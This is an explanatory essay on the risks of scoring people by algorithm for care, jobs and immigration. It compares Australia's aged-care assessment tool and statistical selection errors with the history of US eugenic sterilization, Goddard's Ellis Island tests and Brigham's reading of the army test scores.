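# Using AI to select people for jobs, visas, birth and aid: the risks in the light of the history of eugenics

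## Selecting people by score, and what eugenics was

In selection by score, an institution scores or ranks people and uses the result to decide who gets something valuable, such as a job, a visa, a treatment or a benefit. Institutions first did this with examinations, questionnaires and mental tests, and now they also use software, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI). Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children, is the best documented case of such selection going badly wrong, and critics of AI selection often compare the two. Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on details such as how institutions turn scores into decisions.

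To get government-funded help to go on living at home, an older Australian answers an assessor's questions about health, social supports and the home. This part of the assessment has 13 sections, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*. The answers go into a digital application, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm that applies fixed rules then sorts the applicant into one of eight funding levels, according to Information for Practice's *Australians who need care because of age or disability shouldn’t be reduced*. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that assessors have been unable to change the result since November 2025, and that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), put the queue at about 113,150 people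 in October 2025.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Australian government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department argued that money is short and that a standard method shares it out consistently. It also cited 22,000 live trials of the questions, but the Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool. The investigation did not establish how often the algorithm assesses people wrongly.

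### From a person to a decision

A selection system consists of a criterion (the quality by which the institution says it selects), a way of measuring that quality, and a rule that turns the measurement into a decision about a person. In the Australian case the criterion is need. The target, which is what the government wants to know, is how much help a person requires to live safely at home. This cannot be measured directly, so the assessor records answers to set questions as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the target. The rule then uses cutoffs and a rough ranking. A cutoff is the score at which treatment changes, such as the line between one funding level and the next, so two people with nearly the same score get different amounts of care if they fall on either side of it. A ranking orders people against each other, as the tool's priority categories roughly do for the queue.

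Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many of the harms of automated scoring to the gap between target and proxy, which is easy to miss because both usually go by the same name. COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts as reoffending "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". But police arrest some people who did nothing and never catch others who did. In American health care, some programs choose patients for extra support by predicting what they will cost, on the assumption that those with the greatest needs cost the most. But cost also depends on whether a patient could get to a doctor, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. A model might therefore predict costs accurately and still misjudge who is ill.

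Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and has to be argued for. The argument concerns whether the measure covers the whole quality and nothing else, whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, whether it predicts outcomes that were not used to build it, and what happens to people once an institution acts on it. A measure also has to be repeatable, and some are not. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year on a model that was supposed to measure teacher effectiveness, and 96 the next. It is hard to believe that his teaching had changed that much. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Two risk scores based on arrest records will probably agree with each other, but that is no evidence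 that either is closely related to crime.

Even a fairly valid measure makes errors. A false positive is a person the system selects who lacks the quality it is meant to detect, and a false negative is a person who has the quality but is passed over. Employers discover their false positives when those people do badly at work, but they learn almost nothing about their false negatives, who are working elsewhere or not at all. An employer that checks a score only against its own staff can therefore stay satisfied with a poor one for years. In hiring, the false negatives are harmed because they miss out on a job, whereas in selection for detention or sterilization the harm falls on the false positives.

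### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for 1,000 places, and the institution admits those with the highest scores. Suppose also that applicants' scores and how well they would perform if admitted both follow the bell curve of the normal distribution. The number of admitted people who are also among the 1,000 who would have performed best depends on the correlation between score and performance, which here runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (score and performance put everyone in the same order). That number is about 100 at a correlation of 0, 216 at 0.3 and 324 at 0.5. These figures are calculated from the share of a two-dimensional bell curve that lies in the top tenth on both axes.

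| Correlation of score with performance | Best 1,000: admitted | Best 1,000: rejected | Chance that the 1st on the list outperforms the 1,000th | Chance that the 1,000th outperforms the 2,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | about 100 | about 900 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | about 216 | about 784 | 72% | 54% |
| 0.5 | about 324 | about 676 | 85% | 57% |

When there are 1,000 places, a score that correlates 0.3 with performance selects 216 of the best 1,000 applicants, more than twice as many as a lottery would, and rejects the other 784. Each of these false negatives is matched by a false positive, because someone outside the best 1,000 fills the place. With 2,000 places, the same score would select about 371 of the best 1,000, but also about 1,629 other people.

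The scores look better from the institution's side. Applicants admitted using the 0.3 score perform on average about 0.53 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average applicant. The gain is 0.88 with the 0.5 score and would be 1.75 with a perfect score, while a lottery would give no average gain. An employer therefore has good reason to use even the weak score, though a rejected applicant also has good reason to complain about it.

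The institution's list looks the same in every row of the table, however well the scores predict performance. It runs from 1 to 10,000, with a score to two decimal places beside each name and a line under the thousandth. Random numbers would produce a list that looks just as exact. At a correlation of 0.3, the last person admitted would outperform someone ranked a thousand places lower only 54 times in 100, and would outperform the 1,001st person about 50 times in 100.

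The institution also does not know for certain which row it is in. Employers see the performance only of people they hired, and because those people mostly scored high, the correlation among them is weaker. Psychologists therefore correct it upward. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report that earlier reviews of hiring tests applied this correction wrongly, and that the revised figures often differ a good deal from the old ones. According to *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, the earlier estimates for tests of general mental ability were considerably too high, though some specialists think the revision is premature. In the example, a revision from 0.5 to 0.3 would mean that the institution had found 108 fewer outstanding people than it believed.

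"Performance" is usually a proxy too. Suppose that the 0.5 is a correlation with supervisors' ratings, that the ratings correlate 0.6 with the quality of the work, and that the score is related to the work only through what supervisors happen to reward. Then its correlation with the work is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the institution has slipped down a row without noticing. (If the ratings are merely careless, with errors that have nothing to do with the score, the inference runs the other way and the score is better than it looks.)

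A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it produces markedly worse results for one group, whatever the intention. For example, if two groups' scores on the same test have the same spread but the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower, a cutoff that admits 10 percent of the first group admits about 3.7 percent of the second. A cutoff that admits half of the first group admits about 31 percent of the second, so the relative gap widens as places become scarcer. US agencies flag such gaps with a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

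The gap in scores may reflect a real difference between the groups in the target, perhaps because one of them had worse schools, or the test may understate what one group can do. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by studying the test's construct validity. Personnel psychologists long assumed that giving mental ability tests less weight would narrow the gap but make predictions much less accurate. If those tests predict less well than the field believed, the loss of accuracy should be smaller too.

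### What eugenics was

Francis Galton, an English statistician and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in a footnote to his *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883). He wanted a short name for "the science of improving stock", and he preferred "eugenics" to "viriculture", which he had tried before. Karl Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* reprints the footnote in full. Pearson was Galton's follower, and the two men developed much of the correlation statistics used in the example above. Galton's definition covered every influence, not only the choice of marriage partners, that would help "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail over the rest.

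Positive eugenics encourages some people to have children, while negative eugenics discourages or prevents others from having them. Galton mostly proposed positive measures, such as endowments to help young people of supposedly superior stock marry early. He wrote little about the repression of everyone else, "believing that it would ensue indirectly as a matter of course". *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* (Cheung, Schmalor and Heine, 2021) describes a quick shift from encouragement to prevention, with laws in the United States, Canada, Japan, Scandinavia and much of Latin America under which doctors forcibly sterilized hundreds of thousands of people.

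Eugenics was respectable. By the 1920s it had popular, elite and official support in Germany, the United States, Great Britain, Italy, Mexico and Canada, among other countries, according to *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*, a fact sheet from the US government's genome research institute, NHGRI. Cheung and colleagues report that every founding editor of the journal *Genetics* endorsed the movement in 1916, and that 376 universities had offered courses on it by 1928. Its champions came from both left and right and included the writers H. G. Wells and George Bernard Shaw. In Norway and the rest of Scandinavia, it appealed to progressives and radical reformers, according to *Decolonising the Present by Colonising the Past*.

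The practices of eugenics varied as much as its supporters. *The problem with reproductive freedom* describes a single history that includes forced sterilization, the Nazi killing of disabled people, selective immigration, feminist campaigns for free birth control, American "fitter family" contests, antenatal clinics and free school meals. Because the word covers such different practices, accusing a hiring program of being eugenic tells us little until we know which features of eugenics it shares. To find out, we have to look at how particular programs worked.

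### Three questions for every case

Galton's book contains a small selection system. Under the heading "Marks for Family Merit", he considers a young man applying for permanent employment. Galton observes that an examination shows what the candidate can do now, while the employer wants to know how he will turn out, which is a sensible thing to try to predict. As proxies, Galton suggests the occupations of the candidate's male relatives, including his two grandfathers, and the ages at which family members died, all of which are easy to verify. But a run of good occupations also reflects money, schooling and connections, and a scheme that rewards it would pass on advantage under the name of heredity.

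Galton conceded that nobody yet knew how well such facts predicted anything, and he called for a statistical study to set the marks. He still expected the scheme to have a very great effect, even if "family merit, however defined" counted "for however little" in examinations, and thought it might "set a great social avalanche in motion". Official recognition would show that ancestry had a current value, and families would start to collect their histories and consider more carefully whom they married.

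Three questions therefore apply to each of the historical programs and present systems. The first is how people set the criterion, including who chose the proxy and what it picked up besides the target. The second is which experts, courts, officials or markets made the system acceptable. Galton spoke of giving natural nobility a "guinea stamp", and he saw that people could accept the stamp before anyone had tested the quality it was supposed to certify. The third is how the system expanded, whether to new groups, new criteria or harsher consequences.

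The answers matter more as scoring gets cheaper. Examiners using paper tests had to interview people or at least mark their sheets, and the expense limited how many people one bad criterion could affect. Software largely removes that limit. With ten million applicants for a million places, selecting by the 0.3 score would turn away 784,000 of the best million, and would cost little more per head than before, probably less. Human assessors differ, so someone misjudged by one may do better with another, but a single rule misjudges the same sort of person every time. An agency that has already paid for a score can also try it on another group for almost nothing, which makes it easier to expand its use.

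One advantage of a written rule over the private judgments of a thousand assessors is that outsiders can inspect it, provided they are allowed to see it. The Australian department published information about its classification algorithm on October 6, 2026, eleven months after the results became binding on assessors. EconoTimes reported that the Ombudsman welcomed the release but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a single assessment.

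## Sterilization of the "feeble-minded" in the United States

Indiana passed the world's first sterilization law in 1907, and 31 other states had followed by 1937. According to *Eugenics, sterilization, and historical memory in the United States*, doctors acting under these laws sterilized more than 60,000 people, mostly in state hospitals for the "insane" and state homes for the "feeble-minded". About 20,000 of the operations took place in California. The laws were meant to prevent the birth of children who would inherit a mental defect. Nobody could observe in advance what a child would inherit, so institutions relied on diagnoses, which often came from a test.

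### Morons, imbeciles and idiots

Alfred Binet designed a test in France to identify feeble-minded children, and the American psychologist Henry Goddard brought it to the United States in 1908. The test gave each person a mental age, the age at which the average child earns the same score. *And the North Carolina Morons Lived* (Wilds, 2019) explains that Goddard added three grades. An "idiot" had a mental age of one or two, an "imbecile" three to seven, and a "moron" eight to twelve. The intelligence quotient (IQ) was at first mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as the average six-year-old had an IQ of 60. Eugenicists generally put the cutoff for feeble-mindedness at 70. They worried most about "morons" because a moron could pass for normal.

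The diagnosis also covered much that no test measured. Paul Popenoe, a Californian eugenicist, wrote in 1915 that a feeble-minded person was "incapable of performing his duties as a member of society" in the position he was born to. A truant or a pauper might meet that definition whatever their test score, and it did not mention heredity. The IQ cutoff was not binding either. In 1942 the Sonoma State Home, California's main institution for the feeble-minded, proposed to sterilize a 15-year-old boy with an IQ of 75, whose file was largely about drunkenness, a knife fight and a local gang. His father objected through a priest, but the boy was sterilized the following year.

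### A girl at Sonoma

In 1937 a 16-year-old girl was living at Sonoma because she had stolen from friends and neighbors and once from a service station. She also had an IQ of 75, and her record noted "very good scholastic standing". Fred Butler, the superintendent, thought she should go home on parole and continue school, but he wanted her sterilized first. Her father, an Italian, refused consent. Butler asked the Department of Institutions in Sacramento for permission to overrule him, the department agreed, and in 1938 a surgeon operated on her fallopian tubes.

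Butler wanted the girl sterilized because she could manage outside the institution. Sonoma kept the sexes apart, so a patient who would never leave was unlikely to have children, while one fit for school or a job might. Butler reported in the 1920s that Sonoma sterilized most of its patients before parole, and other institutions had similar policies. A system supposedly aimed at the most defective therefore tended to select the more capable.

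From 1936 the department had a printed form for sterilization requests, Form 787. Staff typed in the patient's personal, family and clinical history and ticked a box that repeated the wording of the statute. One surviving form, from 1941, concerns a 17-year-old whom researchers call by the pseudonym Dolores Chavez. She was an orphan and a ward of the juvenile court, and Pacific Colony, the state's other home for the feeble-minded, classed her as a "middle moron" with an IQ of 56. On the form she was also described as a truant and a "behavior problem". Her guardian refused consent, but the superintendent authorized the operation, and surgeons sterilized her two weeks later. The department sometimes approved requests on the day they arrived, according to *States of Eugenics* (Wellerstein, 2011).

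California's first sterilization statute, passed in 1909, allowed the operation whenever "in the opinion of the medical superintendent" it would benefit a patient's "physical, mental or moral condition". The superintendent had to consult two state officials, and any two of the three could decide. Later versions mentioned heredity and added new grounds, including "marked departures from normal mentality", but superintendents kept their discretion and used it very differently. Fred Clark, at Stockton State Hospital, believed that vasectomy invigorated male patients, a theory that even most eugenicists doubted. Leonard Stocking, at Agnews State Hospital, thought heredity had only minor importance in psychology. Agnews always had more patients than Sonoma, but by 1950 it had sterilized 799 people and Sonoma 5,530. Part of that gap may reflect the patients' ages. Butler, at Sonoma, was the most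 committed eugenicist of the three, but even he wrote in 1930 that Sonoma had come to "practically disregard whether they are the hereditary or non-hereditary type". His reason was that a feeble-minded mother could rarely care for children properly. The institution that sterilized the most people had thus changed its criterion from heredity to fitness as a parent, and nobody had tested whether an IQ score measured that either.

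Patients had no right of appeal. In 1939 Sara Rosas Garcia, a widow with nine children, went to court to stop Pacific Colony from sterilizing her eldest daughter, Andrea. Her lawyer argued that the law provided no hearing. The judges turned her down by two votes to one, and the dissenter wrote that such power without a hearing "partakes of the essence of slavery". The Colony sterilized Andrea in 1941.

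### How sterilization became respectable

The early sterilization laws had little effect outside California. By 1921, fifteen states had passed such laws, but courts had struck down five and a legislature had repealed another. In other states, doctors feared lawsuits or gave up on the paperwork. California's attorney general had declared his state's law constitutional in 1910, which helps to explain why almost 80 percent of the country's 3,233 reported sterilizations had taken place there.

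Harry Laughlin, who also advised Congress on immigration, wanted to fix the other states' laws. He worked at the Eugenics Record Office in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which the zoologist Charles Davenport had set up in 1910 with money from Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow. She gave more than half a million dollars over eight years, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington then took over the funding. The office trained field workers to collect family histories from across the country. These histories were poor evidence of heredity, since families share homes and incomes as well as genes, but the office gave eugenics an archive, a staff and the backing of a leading scientific institution.

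In 1922 Laughlin published a survey of about five hundred pages on sterilization, together with a model law for states to copy. The law covered what he called the "socially inadequate" classes, including the feeble-minded, the insane, the epileptic, the blind, the deaf and the "dependent", among whom he counted orphans, the homeless and paupers. He wanted an unbroken "chain of mandates" from the appointment of officials to the surgery, with no room for a doctor's preferences. By this standard he judged even California's law ineffective, counting seven uses of "may" in it, although he praised the state for using its law more than any other.

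Virginia based a law on Laughlin's model in 1924, and its officials then chose Carrie Buck, a young woman at the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, for a test case. Her mother lived there too, and examiners had pronounced her baby daughter feeble-minded. The officials supplied Buck with a lawyer who favored their cause, and Laughlin provided an expert deposition without meeting her. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". In making the comparison, he assumed that feeble-mindedness passed from parent to child, which was the point in dispute.

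Historians, especially Paul Lombardo, later showed that the case for sterilizing Buck had little basis. Her lawyer had served on the Colony's board, and he called no witnesses for her. Buck said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her, and the foster family had her committed once she was pregnant. Her daughter Vivian made the honor roll before she died at eight.

Other states took the decision as permission. By 1932, 27 of them had laws in force, and operations nationwide peaked that year at just over 3,900. German officials pointed to California's record when they began their own program in 1933.

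### What geneticists said

Eugenicists often attributed feeble-mindedness to a single recessive gene, which has its effect only in people who inherit it from both parents. T. H. Morgan, whose work on fruit flies showed that chromosomes carry the genes, called that claim "extravagant" in *Evolution and Genetics* (Morgan, 1925), two years before the Supreme Court ruled. He wrote that nobody had defined where feeble-mindedness began or ended, and nobody knew how many different physical defects could produce it or how often syphilis was the cause. Published pedigrees showed generations of crime and drink, but he noted that those families lived in conditions that might have "swamp[ed] a family of average persons", and that parents could have passed their troubles to their children by example. He recommended more study of the social causes.

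Even if the single-gene theory had been right, sterilization would have worked very slowly. Suppose 1 percent of the population has two copies of such a gene and people choose partners without regard to it. Then 18 percent carry one copy, which they can pass on without showing any sign of it. If a state sterilized every affected person before they had children, the affected share would fall from 1 percent to about 0.83 percent after one generation, and to 0.25 percent after ten, or roughly 250 years. Morgan argued more generally that by the time a recessive defect shows itself, the gene may already be widespread.

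Morgan's dissent had limits. In the same chapter he supposed that "eliminating a few of the extreme disorders" might improve the average of the human race. Hales (2023), in *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics*, quotes a 1942 letter from Ezra Gosney, who had founded the Human Betterment Foundation to promote sterilization. According to Gosney, Morgan had agreed to join the foundation's board and said of its pamphlet that he "would not change a word". This account is secondhand, and Hales is defending another member of the board, but the letter fits Morgan's earlier hedging. Hales also argues that two popular quotations against eugenics, attributed to the scientists Lancelot Hogben and Hermann Muller, are fabricated. In the paper that supposedly denounced eugenics, Muller called the sterilization of "genetic imbeciles" unquestionable. Many of the best-informed critics doubted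 the evidence for particular claims without opposing sterilization itself, and a legislator could easily have missed the difference.

### Whom the institutions chose

Much of what historians know about California's patients comes from microfilm that a researcher found in 2007, containing about 19,000 sterilization recommendations. In *Racialization and Reproduction*, Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues (2023) combined digitized recommendation forms from 1920 to 1945 with complete census records. The forms gave the number of people recommended for sterilization each year, by sex and place of birth. The censuses of 1920, 1930 and 1940 gave the number living in the institutions, and the researchers estimated the years in between. They could then compare rates among people living in the institutions, rather than each group's share of those sterilized, which can be high simply because more of the group's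 members are in institutions.

| Born in | Women: rate relative to US-born women | Men: rate relative to US-born men |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| China, India, Japan, Korea or the Philippines | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| Other foreign countries | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Asian-born women were sterilized at twice the rate of US-born women, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.61 to 2.48. Asian-born men did not have a higher rate than US-born men overall, but their rate was 1.31 times as high before 1933 and 0.73 times as high afterwards. The researchers could not explain the reversal.

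The groups were small, with only 85 Asian-born women among the 13,499 people analyzed. Birthplace was missing from about a quarter of the forms, but the excess among women remained, though smaller, even when the researchers assumed that everyone with a missing birthplace was US-born. More seriously, they could not adjust for age or institution. About 30 percent of Asian-born inmates were at Stockton, compared with 13 percent of the US-born, and Clark was promoting vasectomies there until 1929. That might explain some of the early excess among men, but hardly the excess among women. Age probably explains much of the low figures for other immigrants, since more than half of those inmates were 50 or older.

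People with Spanish surnames, most of them of Mexican origin, made up 16 percent of sterilized patients on average across the institutions and 29 percent at Pacific Colony, although Mexican-origin people were never more than 6.5 percent of the state's population between 1910 and 1940. An early analysis estimated that patients with Spanish surnames faced 2.5 times the average patient's risk of sterilization, and girls under 18 among them 3.8 times. The same team's fuller study in 2018 found a smaller excess risk, about 59 percent for women and 23 percent for men. The files also contain open contempt. When Butler asked to overrule one boy's mother, he described the boy's parentage as "a low grade Mexican type".

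Wellerstein argues that unchecked local discretion explains California's program better than eugenic ideology does. This is a convincing explanation of the differences between hospitals. But superintendents who were free to decide still needed some idea of who was unfit, and in these files that idea often came from prejudice against Mexican families. Those families also resisted more than any others. When Pacific Colony recommended Celia Ramirez (another pseudonym) for sterilization in 1936, her parents enlisted the Mexican consulate, and her name does not appear on the Colony's lists of sterilized patients.

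Utah's program was smaller but unusually intensive. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) confirmed 830 sterilizations between 1925 and 1974. In 1947, eugenicists congratulated the state on sterilizing a far larger share of its residents than any other state. At least 80 percent of the patients were white. Among the fewer than half whose ages are known, the most common age group was 15 to 19, and one child was under ten. These ages lean toward the young because the institution's data left out birth years before 1929. One of the first patients, in 1928, was a teenage girl who had told a local religious leader that a family member was repeatedly raping her. He did not believe her. The state hospital diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilized her.

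By the 1950s it was increasingly clear that genetics could not justify Utah's law, which required a finding that the patient's children would probably inherit the condition. In 1961 the legislature replaced that test with one that asked whether the person was "unlikely to be able to perform properly the functions of parenthood". Butler had informally made the same change thirty years earlier. Sterilizations continued into the 1970s.

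### North Carolina reaches beyond the institutions

In California and Utah, the people at risk of sterilization were inmates, but North Carolina's 1929 law also allowed counties to approve and pay for the sterilization of mentally disabled residents living at home. The state supreme court struck the law down in 1933 because it provided neither notice nor a hearing, and within about two months the legislature passed a new law that provided both. The new law created a Eugenics Board of five officials, including the attorney general and the commissioner of public welfare, to rule on petitions from physicians and county officials. Wilds notes that social workers could start a case, even against someone who had never been in an institution. A family that asked for welfare could therefore come to the notice of people who could petition for sterilization.

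North Carolina's Eugenics Board approved more than 1,500 sterilizations in the 1940s and more than 4,600 in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Nichols's *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)*. In the late 1940s the board conceded in its own reports that the numbers were probably too low to change the state's genetic makeup significantly. Even so, the legislature raised the board's budget in 1947, and a year later the board sent welfare and medical officials a manual encouraging them to refer more people. The Human Betterment League, a private group of wealthy and professional people, promoted the program with brochures, lectures and films.

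White women made up more than three-quarters of those sterilized until well into the 1950s, according to the online encyclopedia NCpedia, partly because few Black residents received welfare and few of the state's institutions admitted them. Once benefits opened to minorities, sterilizations among them rose. Published accounts conflict on the racial totals for the whole program, but they agree that it shifted toward minorities. In The Conversation, researchers reported a preliminary finding that Black women were sterilized at more than three times the rate of white women between 1950 and 1966. Both findings can be true because white women were a much larger group. The researchers also describe a 20-year-old Black single mother, whom they call Bertha, whose case came before the board in August 1964. She had been orphaned as a child, had little schooling and had an IQ score of 62. The board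 recommended the "protection of sterilization", and her guardian signed the form without her input.

North Carolina had the hearings that Garcia's lawyer had asked for in California, and Utah had hearings and appeals. Despite these safeguards, both states sterilized people for decades. A hearing lets a patient dispute the facts, but it helps little if the officials accept a low score and a second-hand account of someone's sex life as good evidence.

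### How the programs stopped

In California, sterilization ended almost unnoticed. Butler retired in 1949, when Sonoma was performing 53 percent of the state's operations. That year Governor Earl Warren, appalled by the condition of the mental hospitals, appointed Frank Tallman to run the system. Tallman came from Ohio, which had never had a sterilization law, and he wanted to bring the superintendents under central control. A 1951 revision of the law added notice, hearings and an appeal, and his department began to demand much more evidence of need and consent. Sterilizations fell by 80 percent between 1951 and 1952, and by 1960 there were fewer than six a year. Officials did not mention Nazi Germany or reproductive rights, and the *Sacramento Bee* gave the new law a single line in its smallest type. The added paperwork probably reduced sterilizations because the new administrators had little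 interest in sterilizing anyone. The legislature did not repeal the law until 1979.

North Carolina's board approved only 320 sterilizations between 1969 and 1974, as civil rights and women's groups attacked such programs. In 1974 the legislature handed the decisions to county courts, and in 1977 it abolished the board's successor. In 2013 the state set aside $10 million to compensate survivors. It turned away many applicants because the board had no record of their operations, which judges or social workers had approved without consulting it.

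By then a similar practice had come to light in California's prisons. A state audit found that doctors had sterilized 144 imprisoned women between 2005 and 2013 without following the required procedures, and that in 39 cases the consent process was deficient. For *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation*, Avila and James (2024) interviewed a woman who had agreed to have two growths removed and learned from a nurse that she had had a full hysterectomy. One prison doctor told a reporter that the operations cost little "compared to what you save in welfare paying for these unwanted children". In 2014 California banned sterilization in its prisons except to save a patient's life or when no other treatment would meet a medical need.

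## Intelligence tests and immigration quotas in the United States, 1913–1924

Henry Goddard, who had brought Binet's test to America, took it to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York Harbor. Steerage passengers spent two or three hours there while doctors gave them physical and mental examinations, according to Mullan's *Mental Examination of Immigrants* (1917). Goddard suspected that such a brief inspection missed many "morons", and in 1913 he set out to see whether a test could identify them.

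### Six groups of steerage passengers

Staff from Goddard's laboratory at the Vineland Training School in New Jersey spent two and a half months on Ellis Island studying six small groups of steerage passengers. They picked out two of the groups, 20 Italians and 19 Russians, by sight as probably defective. The other four groups, 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians, were meant to represent the average immigrant. To choose them, the staff waited until the government doctors had removed everyone they recognized as defective, then passed over anyone who looked obviously intelligent.

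Interpreters questioned every group except the Jewish one, whose examiner spoke their language. The usual scoring classed 25 of the 30 Jewish adults (83 percent) as feeble-minded, 2 as borderline and 3 as normal. *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (The Survey, 1917) reports these figures but mistakenly calls the group Russian. The other groups did about as badly, so Goddard concluded that the interpreters had not distorted the results. But the immigrants faced other handicaps besides translation. Examiners asked them to draw a design from memory, although many had never held a pencil, and to repeat six digits, which is harder in a language where the word for "four" has three syllables. Sixty percent lost credit because they defined a table or a horse by its use ("to eat on", "to ride").

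Among the people chosen by sight, the test classed 94 percent of the Italians and all of the Russians as feeble-minded. These results do not confirm that the selection by sight was accurate, because about four in five of the supposedly average passengers had also failed the test.

Goddard conceded that readers would think his result impossible. WGBH's *It took a eugenicist to come up with moron* (2014) quotes his answer that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity". He also tried a more lenient scale, made up only of questions that at least 75 percent of the immigrants had passed, and about 40 percent still fell short. But this scale compared immigrants with each other, and a standard drawn from a group's own answers will nearly always leave some of its members below the line. Falling short therefore could not show that an immigrant had a mental defect.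 Goddard nevertheless worried that the scale was too easy for "prospective American citizens".

In *Mental Tests and the Immigrant* (1917), Goddard wrote that he had not tried to determine the percentage of feeble-minded people among immigrants, or even among the four nationalities he named, but added that the true figures would be only a little lower than his results because so few immigrants were obviously intelligent. He also thought that poverty probably explained the low scores better than heredity did, in which case the immigrants' children would be normal. Two years after the tests, his staff looked for 50 of the immigrants and got news of only five, all of them doing well. One, with a mental age of about seven, had worked for more than a year as a chambermaid at a military academy.

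Accounts of Goddard's paper gave his disclaimer little or no attention. The Survey published a summary on the day the paper came out, which mentioned the disclaimer near the end but carried a headline stating that two immigrants in five were feeble-minded. A much later Macmillan textbook caption, *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, reports that an expert of the time found 80 percent of "the Hungarians" and 79 percent of "the Italians" feeble-minded, as if he had tested whole nations. Psychologists were still arguing about what the figures represented when Samelson replied to four of them in *H. H. Goddard and the immigrants* (1982).

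Goddard reported that deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350 percent in 1913 and 570 percent in 1914, compared with the average of the previous five years. Even so, *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (1917) reports that officials turned away only 1,247 people as mentally defective in 1914, roughly one in a thousand of the year's arrivals. If the doctors had adopted even Goddard's lenient standard, they would have turned away hundreds of times as many.

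### The army tests

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the army to test its recruits. His examiners tested close to 2 million men, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*. Men who could read English took a test called Alpha. The rest, and those who did badly on Alpha, took Beta, which consisted of mazes, pictures and number puzzles, with instructions given in pantomime. Men who failed Beta were supposed to have an individual examination, but the examiners were in a hurry and skipped many of them.

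About half the recruits scored at or below the level of a "moron". The average white recruit had a mental age of about 13, and Goddard's moron grade ran up to 12, so the cutoff was close to the middle of the adult population. It seems more likely that the cutoff was too high than that half the army was mentally defective. Critics of the conclusions psychologists drew from the tests included the journalist Walter Lippmann and the anthropologist Franz Boas.

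The army made modest use of the scores. Examiners recommended about 8,000 men for discharge and assigned another 19,000 to labor and noncombat battalions. The results stayed in use longer in the debate over immigration, because the examiners had recorded where recruits were born.

### Brigham's reading

Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the army tests, reanalyzed the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923). He converted the scores from all the examinations to one scale, on which white recruits born in the United States averaged 13.77 and white recruits born abroad 12.05. He then grouped the immigrants by how long they had lived in the country. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, gives the share of men whose score came from the English examination.

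| Years in the United States | Men | Average score | Scored on Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3,576 | 11.41 | 19% |
| 6–10 | 4,287 | 11.74 | 26% |
| 11–15 | 1,897 | 12.47 | 41% |
| 16–20 | 771 | 13.55 | 66% |
| Over 20 | 764 | 13.82 | 73% |
| Born in the US (white) | 81,465 | 13.77 | 77% |

The obvious explanation is that people do better on American tests after living in America. The draft's age limit was 31, so immigrants who had lived in the country for more than 20 years had arrived as children, and most had presumably gone to American schools. These immigrants scored the same as the native-born. Brigham concluded instead that the men had not improved and that each new wave of immigrants was less intelligent than the last.

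Brigham's main argument concerned language. If English explained the pattern, scores should rise with length of residence on Alpha but not on Beta, which required no English. They rose by about 1.1 points on each, so he inferred a difference in inborn intelligence. But men who were used to pencils, printed figures and working against the clock still had an advantage on Beta, and immigrants could become used to all of these in an American school or factory. Comparing scores within each examination also leaves out more than half of the gap. If the newest arrivals had been split between the two examinations in the same proportions as the longest residents, with the same average on each, their overall average would have risen from 11.41 to about 12.8. This difference in who took which examination accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points Brigham had to explain, and it is associated with being able to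 read English. Abler men may have learned English sooner, but the longest residents had also had the most time to learn it.

Brigham knew of the complaint that the tests rewarded a typically American habit of hurrying. He wrote that if so, "we are indeed fortunate, for this is America", because failing to cope with such a situation was an undesirable trait in an immigrant. A few pages later he wrote that "we must assume that we are measuring native or inborn intelligence". These positions conflict, because a test of how well a man has adapted to America may be useful but cannot show what his children will inherit.

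Brigham had some evidence that the tests measured more than schooling. A group of 660 officers who had never gone beyond eighth grade slightly outscored 13,943 native-born recruits who had. Since the army chose officers partly for ability, this suggests that the Alpha test measured something useful. But this result does not show that the scores could be used to compare a man raised in Ohio with one who had recently come from Sicily.

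The immigration records also fit Brigham's theory badly. The sources of immigration changed most sharply around 1898, when Germany's share fell from 18.7 to 4.8 percent and Italy's rose from 12.4 to 25.8 percent. The men who arrived just after that change scored almost as well as those who came before it. The large drop in scores, from 13.55 to 12.47, came with the next group, who arrived from much the same countries. Brigham noted this in a chart caption. He concluded that each country must also be sending progressively worse people, but he had not divided any country's scores by length of residence, because the samples were too small.

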